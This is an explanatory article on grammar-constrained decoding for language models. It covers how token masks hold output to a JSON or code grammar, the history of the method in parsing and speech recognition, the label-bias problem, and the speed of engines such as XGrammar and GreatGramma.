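# Grammar-constrained decoding: how language models are held to a format, and why valid steps can make a wrong whole

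## What does constrained decoding do, and what does it guarantee?

Constrained decoding is a way of generating text with a language model so that the output fits a prescribed format. Before each small piece of text is added, a checking program rules out every piece that would break the format, and the next piece is chosen from the rest. Developers use it mainly when another program will read the output, as with data records, database queries, configuration files and calls to web services. Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* that the format matters in these cases because a missing quotation mark or an extra comma can make a parser, the routine that reads formatted text, reject the whole output.

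### Tokens and how the software picks them

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a few punctuation marks. Its vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens. Given a prompt and the output so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, appends it to the output and runs the model again, until it picks a special end token or reaches the token budget, the maximum number of tokens it may produce. The model's probability for the whole output, written p(y), is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens picked.

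Greedy choice takes the most probable token at every step. Sampling draws each token at random, in proportion to its probability. Beam search extends several partial outputs at once and keeps the most probable ones after each extension. The method affects the text produced. In an example from the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), greedy choice continues "Once upon a time," with a young girl in a small village, while sampling continues it with rivers that ran backwards.

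Constrained decoding works with all three because it only changes the probabilities before each token is chosen, as Geng, Josifoski and colleagues (2023) noted in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning*. It needs access to those probabilities, so users of commercial services such as OpenAI's could not use it in 2023. Providers have since built the method into their own interfaces.

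### Grammars and schemas

A grammar, written G, is a finite set of rules that defines which strings are allowed. Bhat and colleagues use one with four rules, for sums with brackets:

```
E → A
E → A + E
A → N
A → ( E )
```

N stands for a number with one or more digits. We produce a string by starting from E and repeatedly replacing a symbol with the right-hand side of a matching rule, until only digits, plus signs and brackets remain. For example, E becomes `A + E`, the A becomes `( E )`, and a few more replacements give `(1+2)+3`. The language of the grammar, L(G), is the set of all strings the rules can produce. It contains `1+2` but not `1+`, although `1+` can be extended to a string in L(G).

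The rule for N is simpler than the others. It describes a run of digits, which a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise. Languages of this kind are called regular, and the familiar notation for them is the regular expression. Such a machine can't recognise brackets nested to arbitrary depth, because it would need to track how many are still open, such as two after `((1` or five after `(((((1`, and a fixed number of states can only count so far. A context-free grammar can describe this nesting. The machine that recognises its strings has a stack, which gains an item for each opening bracket and loses one for each closing bracket. Under the four rules above, `)` is allowed after `(1` but not after `1`, and the machine can distinguish the two cases only by its stack.

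JSON, the most common text format for data records, puts records inside records and lists inside lists, so its general grammar is context-free. A schema narrows it down, by describing the fields and types that one particular record must have. Software turns the schema into a grammar by writing the fixed parts (braces, field names, colons) as literal text and putting the rule for the right type in each gap. For a weather request, the result in Bhat and colleagues' illustration looks roughly like this, with the bar meaning "or":

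```
record → { "city" : string , "days" : number , "unit" : unit }
unit   → "C" | "F"
```

Without the grammar, the model in the illustration writes `{city:"Paris", days:3, unit:C,}`. The content is right, but the output lacks several quotation marks and has a stray comma. With the grammar, the model writes `{"city":"Paris","days":3,"unit":"C"}`.

Translating a schema into a grammar sometimes fails. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports that the conversion script it used failed on some schemas in JSON-Mode-Eval, a test set of 100 requests that each come with a schema. In the same experiments, schema-specific grammars, where available, were clearly better than the general JSON grammar at producing records that fit the schema, and the general grammar was better than no grammar.

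### One output, step by step

Suppose a prompt asks how many eggs make a dozen, and the schema requires a record with a single field, x, that holds a positive whole number. The grammar allows `{"x": `, then digits that do not start with zero, then `}`. The correct answer is `{"x": 12}`.

At each step, the checker determines which tokens would leave a valid prefix, meaning a partial output that can still be continued into an allowed string. The resulting list of allowed and forbidden tokens is the token mask. The software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero, rescales the rest to sum to one, and picks the next token. The probabilities below are invented, and tokens missing from a row have probability zero.

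| Output so far | Model's probabilities | Total on allowed tokens | After rescaling | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `Sure` 0.60, `{"` 0.30, `{` 0.05, `The` 0.05 | 0.35 | `{"` 0.86, `{` 0.14 | `{"` |
| `{"` | `x` 0.70, `value` 0.20, `answer` 0.10 | 0.70 | `x` 1.00 | `x` |
| `{"x` | `": ` 0.90, `_value` 0.10 | 0.90 | `": ` 1.00 | `": ` |
| `{"x": ` | `12` 0.50, `"` 0.30, `1` 0.10, `null` 0.10 | 0.60 | `12` 0.83, `1` 0.17 | `12` |
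| `{"x": 12` | `}` 0.80, `,` 0.15, `0` 0.05 | 0.85 | `}` 0.94, `0` 0.06 | `}` |
| `{"x": 12}` | end token 0.95, line break 0.05 | 0.95 | end token 1.00 | end token |

In the first row, the most probable token is `Sure`, the start of a chatty reply. The mask removes it because no allowed string begins with an S. The mask keeps both `{"` and `{`, since the quotation mark can be part of the first token or a separate token. In the fourth row, the mask removes the quotation mark, which would begin a text value where the schema requires a number. The fifth row still allows `0`, because 120 is also a positive whole number.

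This procedure is local masking. Write w for the output so far, v for a candidate token, p(v | w) for the model's probability and A(w) for the set of allowed tokens. The probability of picking v is then

$$q(v \mid w) = \frac{p(v \mid w)\,\mathbf{1}[v \in A(w)]}{\alpha(w)}, \qquad \alpha(w) = \sum_{a \in A(w)} p(a \mid w).$$

The symbol **1**[…] equals one if the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. The divisor α(w), shown in the third column of the table, is the feasible mass, which is the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens before rescaling. It must be above zero, so at least one allowed token must have positive probability at every step, as *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) states.

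The lower the feasible mass, the more the mask changes the model's distribution. At 0.95 the mask changes almost nothing, and at 0.35 it rules out the model's first choice. Real values can be much lower. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) plots a small example in which the feasible mass stays below 0.53 throughout and is near zero for the first few tokens, where the model was more likely to begin an ordinary sentence.

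Rescaling makes no difference to greedy decoding, because it doesn't change the ranking of the surviving tokens. It matters a good deal for sampling. Multiplying the probabilities in the table shows that the model alone would produce this sequence of tokens about 7 times in 100, while local masking produces it about 67 times in 100. Rescaling at every step is not the same as restricting the model to allowed outputs and rescaling once. The mask has to be ready within milliseconds, so practical engines compute much of it in advance.

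### Parsing, fitting the schema, being right

An output can succeed at three levels. It can parse as JSON, fit the schema, and do what the prompt asked, which is called task correctness. `{x: 12}` fails at the first level because JSON field names need quotation marks. `{"x": "12"}` parses but breaks the schema, because it has text where a number should be. `{"x": 13}` parses and fits the schema but fails at task correctness, because the number of eggs should be 12.

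In *TruncProof*, Kato and Tarashima (2026) scored the levels separately on the 100 requests of JSON-Mode-Eval. They used a small model, Gemma2-2B, with greedy decoding and a mask built from the general JSON grammar. All 100 outputs parsed, 62 fitted the schema and 21 matched the reference answer. The drop from 100 to 62 is expected because the mask didn't enforce the schema. The 21 is probably low for the method in general, because the experiment capped each output at 1.1 times the length of the reference answer and their decoder forces the record to close within the limit.

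A mask built from the schema closes the gap between the first two levels. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, ran five small models on 14 tasks and found that between 79% and 100% of outputs fitted the schema without a mask and 100% with one. The mask also corrected some answers. Two models had been writing the prices on a receipt as text, and once the mask forced them to write numbers, the numbers were correct. It did not fix every error. One task called for a web search followed by an email, and the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, produced only the search, with or without the mask. The mask allowed this because the schema required only one call. The study is small and its tasks are hand-made, so the percentages deserve less weight than the examples.

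Even a strong model's reply can fit the schema and still contain wrong values. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, and compared every field of each reply with a reference. The top-ranked model, GPT-5.4, scored 0.993 for fitting the schema, 0.798 for the values in the fields and 0.469 for replies in which every value was correct. The comparison is strict enough to mark "United States" wrong where the reference has "American", which accounts for some of the gap, but hardly all of it.

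### The guarantee and its limits

Constrained decoding guarantees that if generation finishes, meaning that the software picks the end token, the output is a string the grammar allows. This holds because the empty output is a valid prefix (provided the grammar allows at least one string), every allowed token extends a valid prefix to another valid prefix, and the mask allows the end token only when the text so far is in L(G).

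The argument assumes that the mask is both sound, meaning it allows no token that leads to a dead end, and complete, meaning it allows every other token. Bhat and colleagues proved both properties for one algorithm, GreatGramma, using Lean, a system in which a computer checks each step of a proof. They believe this is the first such proof for the whole path from tokens to grammar. The proof relies on assumptions about white space that may not hold for languages such as Python and YAML. It also exposed a mistake in the published algorithm, which in some cases allowed the end token before a symbol was finished. Earlier tests had found that some other engines produced strings outside the grammar or blocked tokens they should have allowed. The method's guarantee therefore applies to a given piece of software only as far as its mask is correct.

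The guarantee means that a valid prefix can be completed, not that the model will complete it. In the table above, the grammar would accept another digit after `12`, and another after that, without end. Longer records give the model more ways to keep going, such as opening another nested list or adding white space. If it reaches the token limit before finishing, the result is a fragment that does not parse. Under Kato and Tarashima's deliberately tight limits, three existing engines gave parseable output in only 1% to 36% of cases, depending on the engine, the model and the search method, mainly because the models used their tokens on spaces and line breaks. Higher limits reduce the problem, but a more carefully built mask cannot remove it, because it is a property of the method.

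The guarantee also does not cover whether the output performs the task correctly. *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a database query that follows the grammar but names a column the database does not have. Reddy and colleagues show a model that must solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and reply in a one-field record. It returns `{"answer": "27"}`. The record is valid, but the answer is wrong, because 27 is the value of 2x − 1 and x is 14.

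### Asking in the prompt, or trying again

One alternative is to describe the format in the prompt. This makes well-formed output more likely, often by a lot, but every malformed output is still possible. Another is to let the model write freely, run the parser, and try again if parsing fails. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches on JSON-Mode-Eval with a budget of 120 tokens. Outlines and XGrammar are two widely used constrained decoding engines. In the second row, which represents retrying, the software drew ten outputs per request and kept one that parsed, if any did.

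| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: parses / fits schema | Seconds per output | Qwen2.5-7B: parses / fits schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema in the prompt only | 63.7% / 57.1% | 1.7 | 93.6% / 87.4% |
| Ten attempts, keep one that parses | 92.0% / 80.9% | 17.4 | 96.0% / 88.3% |
| Outlines | 94% / 90% | 3.5 | 95% / 89% |
| XGrammar | 93% / 85% | 1.6 | 93% / 85% |

For the Llama model, masking matched or beat ten attempts in a fraction of the time. A real retry loop would stop at the first success and so take less time than the table suggests, but it would still have failed on the 8 requests in 100 where all ten attempts failed. The Qwen model had little room to improve, and XGrammar scored slightly below the bare prompt. Retrying also preserves the model's relative preferences among the allowed outputs, because it only discards failures and samples again. Local masking in general does not preserve them,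 and the table does not measure this difference.

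## Where did the idea come from before large language models?

Local masking combines two older techniques: a parser that can tell after each symbol whether the text so far is a valid prefix, and a probability model that ranks the possible continuations. Such parsers existed by 1970, and speech researchers were combining grammars with probabilities by the mid-1970s. Most of their systems compared whole sentences before choosing one, whereas local masking fixes each token before moving to the next.

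### Parsers that stop at the first impossible symbol

*An Efficient Context-Free Parsing Algorithm* (Earley, 1970) describes a parser that reads text from left to right. After each symbol, it lists every way the text so far could fit the grammar. Each entry in the list contains a rule, with a dot marking how much of it the text has already filled, and the position in the text where the rule began.

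Three operations update the list. If the dot stands before a symbol that has its own rules, the predictor adds those rules, each with its dot at the start. If the dot stands before a literal symbol such as a bracket, the scanner compares it with the next symbol in the text and, if they match, puts the entry on the next list with the dot moved forward. When a dot reaches the end of a rule, the completer goes back to the entries that caused that rule to be added and moves their dots forward.

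Take the grammar for sums with brackets, and treat a number as one symbol. The lists after `1` and after `(1` contain these partly or fully matched rules:

```
after 1          after (1
A → N •          A → N •
E → A •          E → A •
E → A • + E      E → A • + E
                 A → ( E • )
```

After `1`, the only symbol that follows a dot is the plus sign, so the text may continue with a plus or stop as a finished sum. A closing bracket matches nothing, so the next list stays empty and the parser rejects the text at that symbol. After `(1`, a closing bracket does follow a dot, so the parser accepts it. A mask needs exactly these symbols after the dots, although Earley used them only to check existing text. His algorithm takes time proportional to the cube of the text's length at worst, and to the length itself for a large class of grammars that seems to include those of most programming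 languages.

Earley's parser treats all permitted continuations alike. Stolcke (1993), in *An Efficient Probabilistic Context-Free Parsing Algorithm that Computes Prefix Probabilities*, extended it to grammars in which every rule has a probability. The prefix probability of a partial string x is the total probability of all complete strings that begin with x, and the probability that v comes next is a ratio of two such totals:

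$$P_{\text{prefix}}(x) = \sum_{y} P(xy), \qquad P(v \mid x) = \frac{P_{\text{prefix}}(xv)}{P_{\text{prefix}}(x)}.$$

If the strings that begin with `(1` have a total probability of 0.16, and those that begin with `(1+` have a total of 0.048, then a plus sign follows `(1` with probability 0.048/0.16 = 0.3. Each total covers every possible ending, so the calculation takes whole strings into account even though it proceeds one symbol at a time. A program that picks symbols by these ratios produces each complete string with exactly its probability under the grammar.

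One of the main results in *Probabilistic Parsing Strategies* is that a parsing strategy can carry over a grammar's probabilities only if it has the correct-prefix property, which means that it stops reading as soon as the text is no longer a valid prefix.

Stolcke's algorithm can compute the totals because the choice of a rule in this kind of grammar depends only on the symbol the rule replaces. In a neural language model, each probability depends on all the preceding text, and no comparable shortcut exists.

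### Speech recognisers that searched only permitted sentences

Speech researchers needed grammars because a recording alone is rarely enough to determine which words someone said. Baker (1975), in *Stochastic Modeling as a Means of Automatic Speech Recognition*, built a recogniser called DRAGON around one large network that contained every sentence of a small grammar, every listed pronunciation of each sentence and every way of stretching it in time. For each moment in the recording and each point in the network, the program stored the score of the best path that reached that point at that moment. To find this score, it multiplied the best score at each previous point by the probability of moving from there and the probability of the observed sound, then kept the highest product. At the end it traced the best path backwards.

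DRAGON searched over whole sequences, so a path with a poor start could still win if the later sounds fitted it. On 102 utterances from five tasks, with vocabularies of 24 to 194 words, it identified 83% of the words correctly but only 49% of the complete utterances, even though its search was restricted to the grammar.

*The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), a doctoral thesis, kept DRAGON's network but dropped the probabilities on its transitions and followed only a few of the best paths in parallel. This saves a great deal of computing but can lose the right sentence if its beginning scores badly. Beam search in today's language models has the same benefit and risk.

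No finite network can represent a grammar with unlimited nesting. In 1989 Moore, Pereira and Murveit, in *Integrating Speech and Natural-Language Processing*, solved this by having a parser build the network piece by piece during the search. Whenever the speech recogniser matched a word, it sent the parser that word and the state in which the word began. The parser sent back the states that could follow and the words that could start in each. Constrained decoding today uses a similar arrangement, with a language model in place of the recogniser.

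One test sentence was "What is the ETA at her destination of Fanning?" Without a grammar, the recogniser returned "Why added ETA at her destination of Fanning", which matched the sound better. With the grammar, it returned the question correctly. Over 24 sentences, the grammar raised word accuracy from 82.6% to 87.8%, or to 85.5% when the search dropped weak paths more aggressively. A cruder grammar, which only listed the words that could follow each word, reached 97.2%. It was much more restrictive, with a perplexity (roughly the number of words to choose from at each point) of 60, compared with 510 for the first grammar.

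The older alternative was to have the recogniser produce a large set of scored words, then have the parser search them for the best grammatical path. Moore and colleagues note that applying the grammar during recognition or afterwards allows the same final set of paths. Removing a word also leaves the other words' scores unchanged, so both methods should choose the same path, except where the search has already dropped some paths. Local masking doesn't guarantee this, because it rescales the scores of the remaining options.

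By the end of the 1990s, researchers knew the drawbacks of strict grammars. Moore (1999), in *Using Natural-Language Knowledge Sources in Speech Recognition*, explains that a recogniser with a strict grammar will get any sentence outside it wrong, however clear the sound, and that the grammar gives no basis for preferring one permitted sentence to another. He adds that early work often dealt only with the search, and that researchers later realised some of their grammars could make recognition worse. Using grammar to adjust a sentence's score, instead of to rule sentences out, helped little where good statistics were available. In a 1993 evaluation on air-travel questions, the research institute SRI combined a statistical word model with a score based on how few grammatical fragments covered a sentence, and the word error rate fell only from 5.4% to 5.2%.

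Weighted transducers gave such combinations a general form. A transducer is a finite-state machine that reads one sequence and writes another. In a weighted transducer, each move also has a score. Mohri, Pereira and Riley show in *Weighted Finite-State Transducers in Speech Recognition* that sound models, pronunciation dictionaries and grammars can all be represented this way. An operation called composition merges machines by feeding the output of one into the next. Pereira and Riley use it in *Speech Recognition by Composition of Weighted Finite Automata* to combine a recogniser's sources of information. Each path through the merged machine satisfies every source and has their combined score.

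Suppose the sound model gives `bribe` 0.6 and `bride` 0.4, and the grammar permits only `bride` at that point. The merged machine keeps `bride` at 0.4, and this low score still counts against the sentence when the search compares it with others. Local masking would raise the score to 1.

### Label bias

Maximum entropy Markov models had the rescaling problem before language models did. These models label each item in a sequence, such as each word with its part of speech. They move from state to state, and at each state they turn their scores for the possible next states into probabilities that sum to one. In 2001, Lafferty, McCallum and Pereira named the resulting fault the label bias problem in *Conditional Random Fields* and illustrated it with an example adapted from Léon Bottou's 1991 thesis.

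In the example, a model must decide whether a sequence of letters spells `rib` or `rob`. The letter r leads into two branches, one for each word, and each branch has only one way forward. Suppose `rob` was slightly more common in training, so its branch gets a probability of 0.55 after the r and the `rib` branch gets 0.45. The next letter is i, which fits the `rib` branch well and the `rob` branch badly, say with scores of 0.9 and 0.1. The final b fits both equally. These numbers are invented.

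| Branch | After r | Score for i | Score for i, rescaled within the branch | Result if the model rescales at every step | Result if it rescales once, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `rib` | 0.45 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| `rob` | 0.55 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.12 |

Because each branch has a single exit, rescaling turns both 0.9 and 0.1 into 1. No later letter can reduce the small lead that `rob` gained at the first letter, so the model outputs `rob` for the input r, i, b. Comparing whole paths does not help either, because rescaling has already removed the evidence against `rob` from the scores.

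A mask can create such one-way states in any language model. When the schema for the egg question left `x` as the only possible field name, the probability of `x` rose from 0.70 to 1.00. It would have risen to 1.00 even if it had started at 0.01.

The remedy that Lafferty and colleagues proposed, the conditional random field, scores each step freely and rescales once over whole sequences:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \exp\Big(\sum_i s(y_{i-1}, y_i, x, i)\Big).$$

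Here x is the input, y a sequence of labels, s the score of one step, and Z(x) the sum of the same exponential over all possible label sequences. Strong evidence late in the sequence can now outweigh a weak preference at the start. The number of sequences is enormous, but each score involves only two neighbouring labels, so multiplying small matrices gives Z(x) exactly.

On artificial data from a noisy version of the `rib` and `rob` network, the conditional random field had an error rate of 4.6% and the maximum entropy Markov model 42%, so the Markov model could barely tell the words apart. The difference was much smaller when tagging real English text with 45 parts of speech, where the error rates were 5.55% and 6.37% respectively. The conditional random field also took far longer to train. How much label bias matters seems to depend on how often the structure leaves few possible next steps,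 which a strict output format does constantly.

Bottou had suggested another solution, merging the two branches and delaying the choice until the letter that distinguishes them. That works for `rib` and `rob`, but merging is not always possible, and in large networks the number of states can explode.

### Neural decoders, 2016 to 2019

Neural networks that generate their output token by token made such exact sums impractical, so researchers returned to making one choice at a time and applied the grammar to each choice.

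An early use of grammar constraints was semantic parsing, which turns a question into a formal query. Xiao, Dymetman and Gardent (2016) trained a network to predict the series of grammar rules that builds the query, and blocked rules that did not fit. Yin and Neubig (2017) did much the same for program code, with a network that builds the program's syntax tree rule by rule. These networks learned the format in training, from grammatical derivations, but each new target language required new training. They scored one rule at a time, though Yin and Neubig used beam search to compare a limited number of partial trees.

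In translation, a customer may require that a technical term appear somewhere in the text. A mask is poorly suited to this, because almost any next word leaves room for the term later. Hokamp and Liu (2017) grouped partial translations by how many of the required words they already contained, and kept the best few in each group. A translation that had just added an awkward term therefore competed only with others that had the same number of required words. The number of groups, and so the amount of computation, grew with the number of required words. Post and Vilar (2018) instead fixed the total number of partial translations and divided it among the groups. Both methods compared several partial translations by the model's probabilities, so they were closer to the speech recognisers than to local masking.

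Deutsch, Upadhyay and Roth (2019) replaced these special-purpose methods with a general one. The user writes the constraint as an automaton, with a stack if needed, and the automaton advances in step with the network. Koo, Liu and He (2024), in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*, credit this paper and another from 2019 with the method now in general use, in which the automaton's current state determines which tokens are masked. Each check covers a single step. The decoder can keep several candidates in a beam, but it doesn't have to.

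### Large models without extra training

Constrained systems of the next few years often still relied on models trained for the task. A system by De Cao and colleagues (2021) limited its output to entries in a fixed list of names, and PICARD (2021) restricted database queries. Synchromesh (Poesia and colleagues, 2022) applied constraints to large pretrained models that wrote code from a few examples in the prompt. It introduced the completion engine, which takes a partial program and returns its permitted continuations. A developer could now change the format by changing the engine, without modifying the model.

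*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) extended this beyond code, with grammars for 14 language-processing tasks. Thirteen of them need an input-dependent grammar, which the software generates anew for each input. In entity disambiguation, for example, a model must decide what a name refers to. For a sentence about two types of electricity, DC and AC, the grammar makes the model repeat the sentence and add one name after "DC", chosen from a short list of candidates that includes "Direct current". A fixed grammar would have to allow all of the roughly 470,000 names in the catalogue.

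Geng and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, including closed information extraction and constituency parsing. Closed information extraction turns a text into facts of the form subject, relation, object, using only names from the database Wikidata. Constituency parsing writes a sentence's grammatical structure as nested brackets. The results below are for LLaMA-33B, the largest model tested, with a few examples in the prompt. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds.

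| Task and measure | No grammar | Fixed grammar | Input-dependent grammar | Best specialised system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information extraction, F1 | 17.5 | 36.0 | – | 34.8 |
| Entity disambiguation, accuracy (%) | 54.1 | 68.2 | 80.3 | 89.4 |
| Constituency parsing, F1 | 42.9 | 47.1 | 54.6 | 95.7 |
| Constituency parsing, valid trees (%) | 64.2 | 72.3 | 100 | 100 |

The grammar helped in every case, and a tighter grammar helped more, as it had in speech recognition. The win over the specialised system in information extraction is less impressive than it looks, because that system had been trained on a different dataset. The last two rows are the most relevant to correctness. With the input-dependent grammar, every tree was valid, meaning that each word appeared once and in order and each bracket closed. The trees still scored only 54.6, on short sentences, while specialised parsers scored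 above 92 on the full test set. The grammar kept the trees valid, but the model was too weak at syntax to reliably produce the right ones.

Beam search exposed a further problem in information extraction. The grammar allows an empty answer, for texts that contain no facts, and LLaMA's top result was always the empty one. Geng and colleagues suspect that the prescribed format is unnatural for the model, which therefore gives it low probabilities that multiply over a long output. For example, if stopping at once has a probability of 0.01, and a correct answer starts with a token at 0.5 and continues with twenty at 0.7, the correct answer has a total probability of about 0.0004 and the empty one ranks higher. Dividing the score by a power of the output's length fixed this for LLaMA-13B once the exponent reached 2.5. Comparing whole outputs therefore does not guarantee a good one, since the most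 probable output that the grammar allows may be useless.

Finding the tokens the grammar permitted also took time. For information extraction, which had 2.7 million entity names to check, it added 69 milliseconds per token, more than the 54 milliseconds LLaMA-7B needed to compute its probabilities. For the other two tasks, which had much smaller grammars, it added 1 and 4 milliseconds.

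## How does the decoder find the allowed tokens at each step?

The masks for the egg question could be worked out by hand, but a real engine has to decide at every step whether each token in the vocabulary is allowed, and Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 tokens. The obvious method is to append each candidate to the text so far and run a parser on the result. *XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) reports that this took 66 milliseconds per token for the general JSON grammar, while Llama-3.1-8B itself needed only about 6 milliseconds per token in the paper's serving tests. Practical engines therefore do most of the checking before generation starts.

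### Tokens that cross the grammar's boundaries

A grammar describes text in units such as brackets, commas, field names and numbers. The model's tokens come from a separate statistical process that gives common runs of characters their own tokens, so the two sets of boundaries often differ, which researchers call token misalignment. A token may hold part of a unit, as when `Par` and `is` make up `Paris`, or several units.

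Take the weather record `{"city":"Paris","days":3,"unit":"C"}`, and suppose the model has written `{"city":"Paris`. Suppose also that its vocabulary contains the token `","`, which closes the city's name, adds a comma and opens the next field name. The checker has to follow each candidate through the grammar one character at a time:

| Candidate token | What its characters do | Result |
|---|---|---|
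| `","` | The first mark ends the name, the comma separates the fields, the second mark opens `"days"` | allowed |
| `ville` | Adds letters to the name | allowed |
| `"}` | The mark ends the name, but the brace would end the record without `days` and `unit` | forbidden |
| `":` | The mark ends the name, but a colon cannot follow a value | forbidden |

The model could also write `","` as three separate tokens. The grammar permits both versions because it defines strings of characters, not sequences of tokens. But the model's probabilities for them can be very different.

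Such tokens are common. Koo and colleagues found that the vocabulary of Google's Gemma models has single tokens that combine a full stop, a closing quotation mark and a closing bracket.

### A lookup table for regular languages

For regular languages, the engine can compute the mask for each of the machine's states in advance, because the allowed next tokens depend only on the current state. Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, used this to build a table that maps each state to its allowed tokens, which became the basis of the Outlines engine.

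For each token, the program finds every state that can read the token's first character. From each of these states, it follows the remaining characters through the machine. If the machine can read them all, the program adds the token to the starting state's list. Willard and Louf illustrate this with a pattern for decimal numbers and a vocabulary of five tokens: `A`, `.`, `42`, `.2` and `1`.

| Text so far | Allowed tokens |
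|---|---|
| nothing | `.`, `42`, `.2`, `1` |
| digits without a decimal point | `.`, `42`, `.2`, `1` |
| a decimal point, with or without digits after it | `42`, `1` |

During generation, the engine tracks the current state and looks up the list of tokens allowed in that state. On average, this takes the same time regardless of vocabulary size. In 2023, the Guidance library instead rematched the whole output at each step for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, so each step took longer as the output grew.

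Building the table can be slow. Koo and colleagues replaced Willard and Louf's special-purpose procedure with the transducers and composition that speech researchers had used. Their transducer reads tokens and writes the characters they contain. It has one loop per token, and all the loops start and end at the same state, so it can spell out any sequence of tokens. Composing it with the machine for the required format gives a new machine that reads tokens directly. The labels on the arrows leaving its current state are the allowed tokens.

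Suppose the format is one or more copies of `foo` followed by `d`, and the vocabulary is `f`, `oo`, `foo`, `for` and `food`. The composed machine accepts `foofood` either as the tokens `foo`, `food` or as `f`, `oo`, `food`. In both cases, the token `food` covers the last `foo` and the `d`, which composition handles without a special rule.

The new method could use existing, efficient software for composition, so it prepared a schema in a few milliseconds, while the 2024 version of Outlines took tens of seconds. On five test patterns, it was 6,850 to 13,400 times faster. It also took less time per token, but Koo and colleagues consider that gain unimportant because both systems needed only microseconds.

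These methods work for many JSON schemas, because a schema usually limits how deeply a record can nest, and when it does, the records that fit it form a regular language.

### Nested structures and the stack

For general JSON, programming languages and schemas that refer to themselves, the engine needs a machine with a stack. XGrammar builds a small finite machine for each rule of the grammar. When one rule uses another, the engine saves its place in the outer rule on the stack, works through the inner rule, and then returns to the saved place. For example, after `{"a":["b`, the stack holds a place in a record, then a place in a list, and on top a position inside a string.

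The stack can grow without limit, so no table can list a mask for every possible stack. Dong and colleagues observed that the engine can check most tokens in advance using only the position at the top of the stack. Inside a string, for example, the token `ville` is always allowed and a raw line break is always forbidden, whatever lies further down. The engine can't check the token `"]` this way, because the quotation mark ends the string and the bracket is then allowed only if the string was inside a list, which depends on the next item down.

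With Llama 3.1's vocabulary and the JSON grammar, only 1,134 of the 128,000 tokens depended on the rest of the stack. XGrammar reduces the tokens it must check during generation to 120 by working out in advance what can follow a finished string anywhere in the grammar. A letter can never follow one, so XGrammar can reject a token such as `"x` before generation starts.

The engine also keeps the table small by storing whichever list is shorter, the allowed tokens or the forbidden ones. Inside a string, almost every token is allowed, so it stores the forbidden ones. After an opening brace, it stores the few that are allowed. This reduced the table from 160 megabytes to 0.46.

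The basic stack machine took 66 milliseconds per token. Merging duplicate positions cut this to 38 milliseconds, and the table cut it to 0.15. Simplifying the rules and rejecting more tokens in advance cut it to 0.018.

### Programming languages

Programming languages have much larger grammars than JSON, and parsing code normally takes two stages. A lexer splits the text into words, such as keywords, variable names and operators, and a parser then checks their order. One of the model's tokens may finish one word, contain another and begin a third, so the engine has to relate tokens to sequences of words.

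Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, explain their solution with a toy language. A word of type B is an `a` followed by one or more `b`s, a word of type C is an `a` followed by one or more `c`s, and the two types must alternate, starting with B. Suppose the text so far is `ab`:

| Next token | Word types it could lead to, including the current word | Result |
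|---|---|---|
| `b` | B | allowed |
| `a` | B B or B C | allowed, as the start of a C |
| `ac` | B C | allowed |
| `ab` | B B | forbidden |
| `aba` | B B B or B B C | forbidden |
| `c` | none | forbidden |

Their engine, GreatGramma, prepares such a table for every state of the lexer, then inverts it to map each sequence of word types to the tokens that could produce it. Many tokens produce the same sequence, so the parser has far fewer sequences to check than there are tokens. The engine also works out in advance which sequences the parser would accept or reject regardless of its stack.

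An earlier engine, SynCode, prepared a similar table for all sequences up to a fixed length, including many that no token can produce. GreatGramma leaves those out, which made its preparation on average 17.71 times faster than SynCode's across simplified grammars for Go, Java and Python. The figures below are for Python and the vocabulary of Llama 3.

| Engine | Preparation | Time per token |
|---|---|---|
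| Outlines | 5 seconds | 13 seconds |
| SynCode | 46 minutes | 71 milliseconds |
| GreatGramma | 2.8 minutes | 30 milliseconds |

Outlines prepared its grammars about 30 times faster than GreatGramma did, but only because it didn't check individual tokens until generation, when it took 13 seconds per token, too slow for most purposes. The tested version of XGrammar failed to compile the Java grammar and crashed or never finished on the other two, while the tested version of SynCode forbade some valid tokens in Go. GreatGramma can also misread valid code, because its lexer always takes the longest possible word. For example, it reads the two closing brackets in the Java type `List<List<T>>` as the single operator `>>`. The test avoided this problem by leaving such types out of the Java grammar.

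The way a developer writes a grammar also affects the speed. *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) proves that two grammars for the same language always give the same masks but can require very different amounts of work. For the language of all strings of `a`s and `b`s, one grammar builds a string a letter at a time. Another joins two shorter strings, so `aba` can be `a` plus `ba` or `ab` plus `a`, and a string of ten letters has 4,862 possible structures. An engine that records all of them has to add 4,950 new ways of splitting the text at the hundredth letter, even though both letters are always allowed. With the letter-by-letter grammar, the work per step stays constant.

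Newer engines need less computation for complex grammars. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* combines the conditions for all tokens into one test, so the engine examines the stack only once per step. Its engine computed masks up to 700 times faster than earlier engines on programming language grammars, and up to 30 times faster on JSON with a schema.

The problem is harder on servers, which generate text for many users together, because the whole batch must wait for its slowest mask. *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026) reports that XGrammar-2, a recent engine, did not finish a batch of 16 outputs within 24 hours when generating Bython, a version of Python that uses braces. After the researchers compressed the set of tokens the engine had to consider, generation took 1.2 to 2 times as long as without a grammar.

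### Engines that forbid too much

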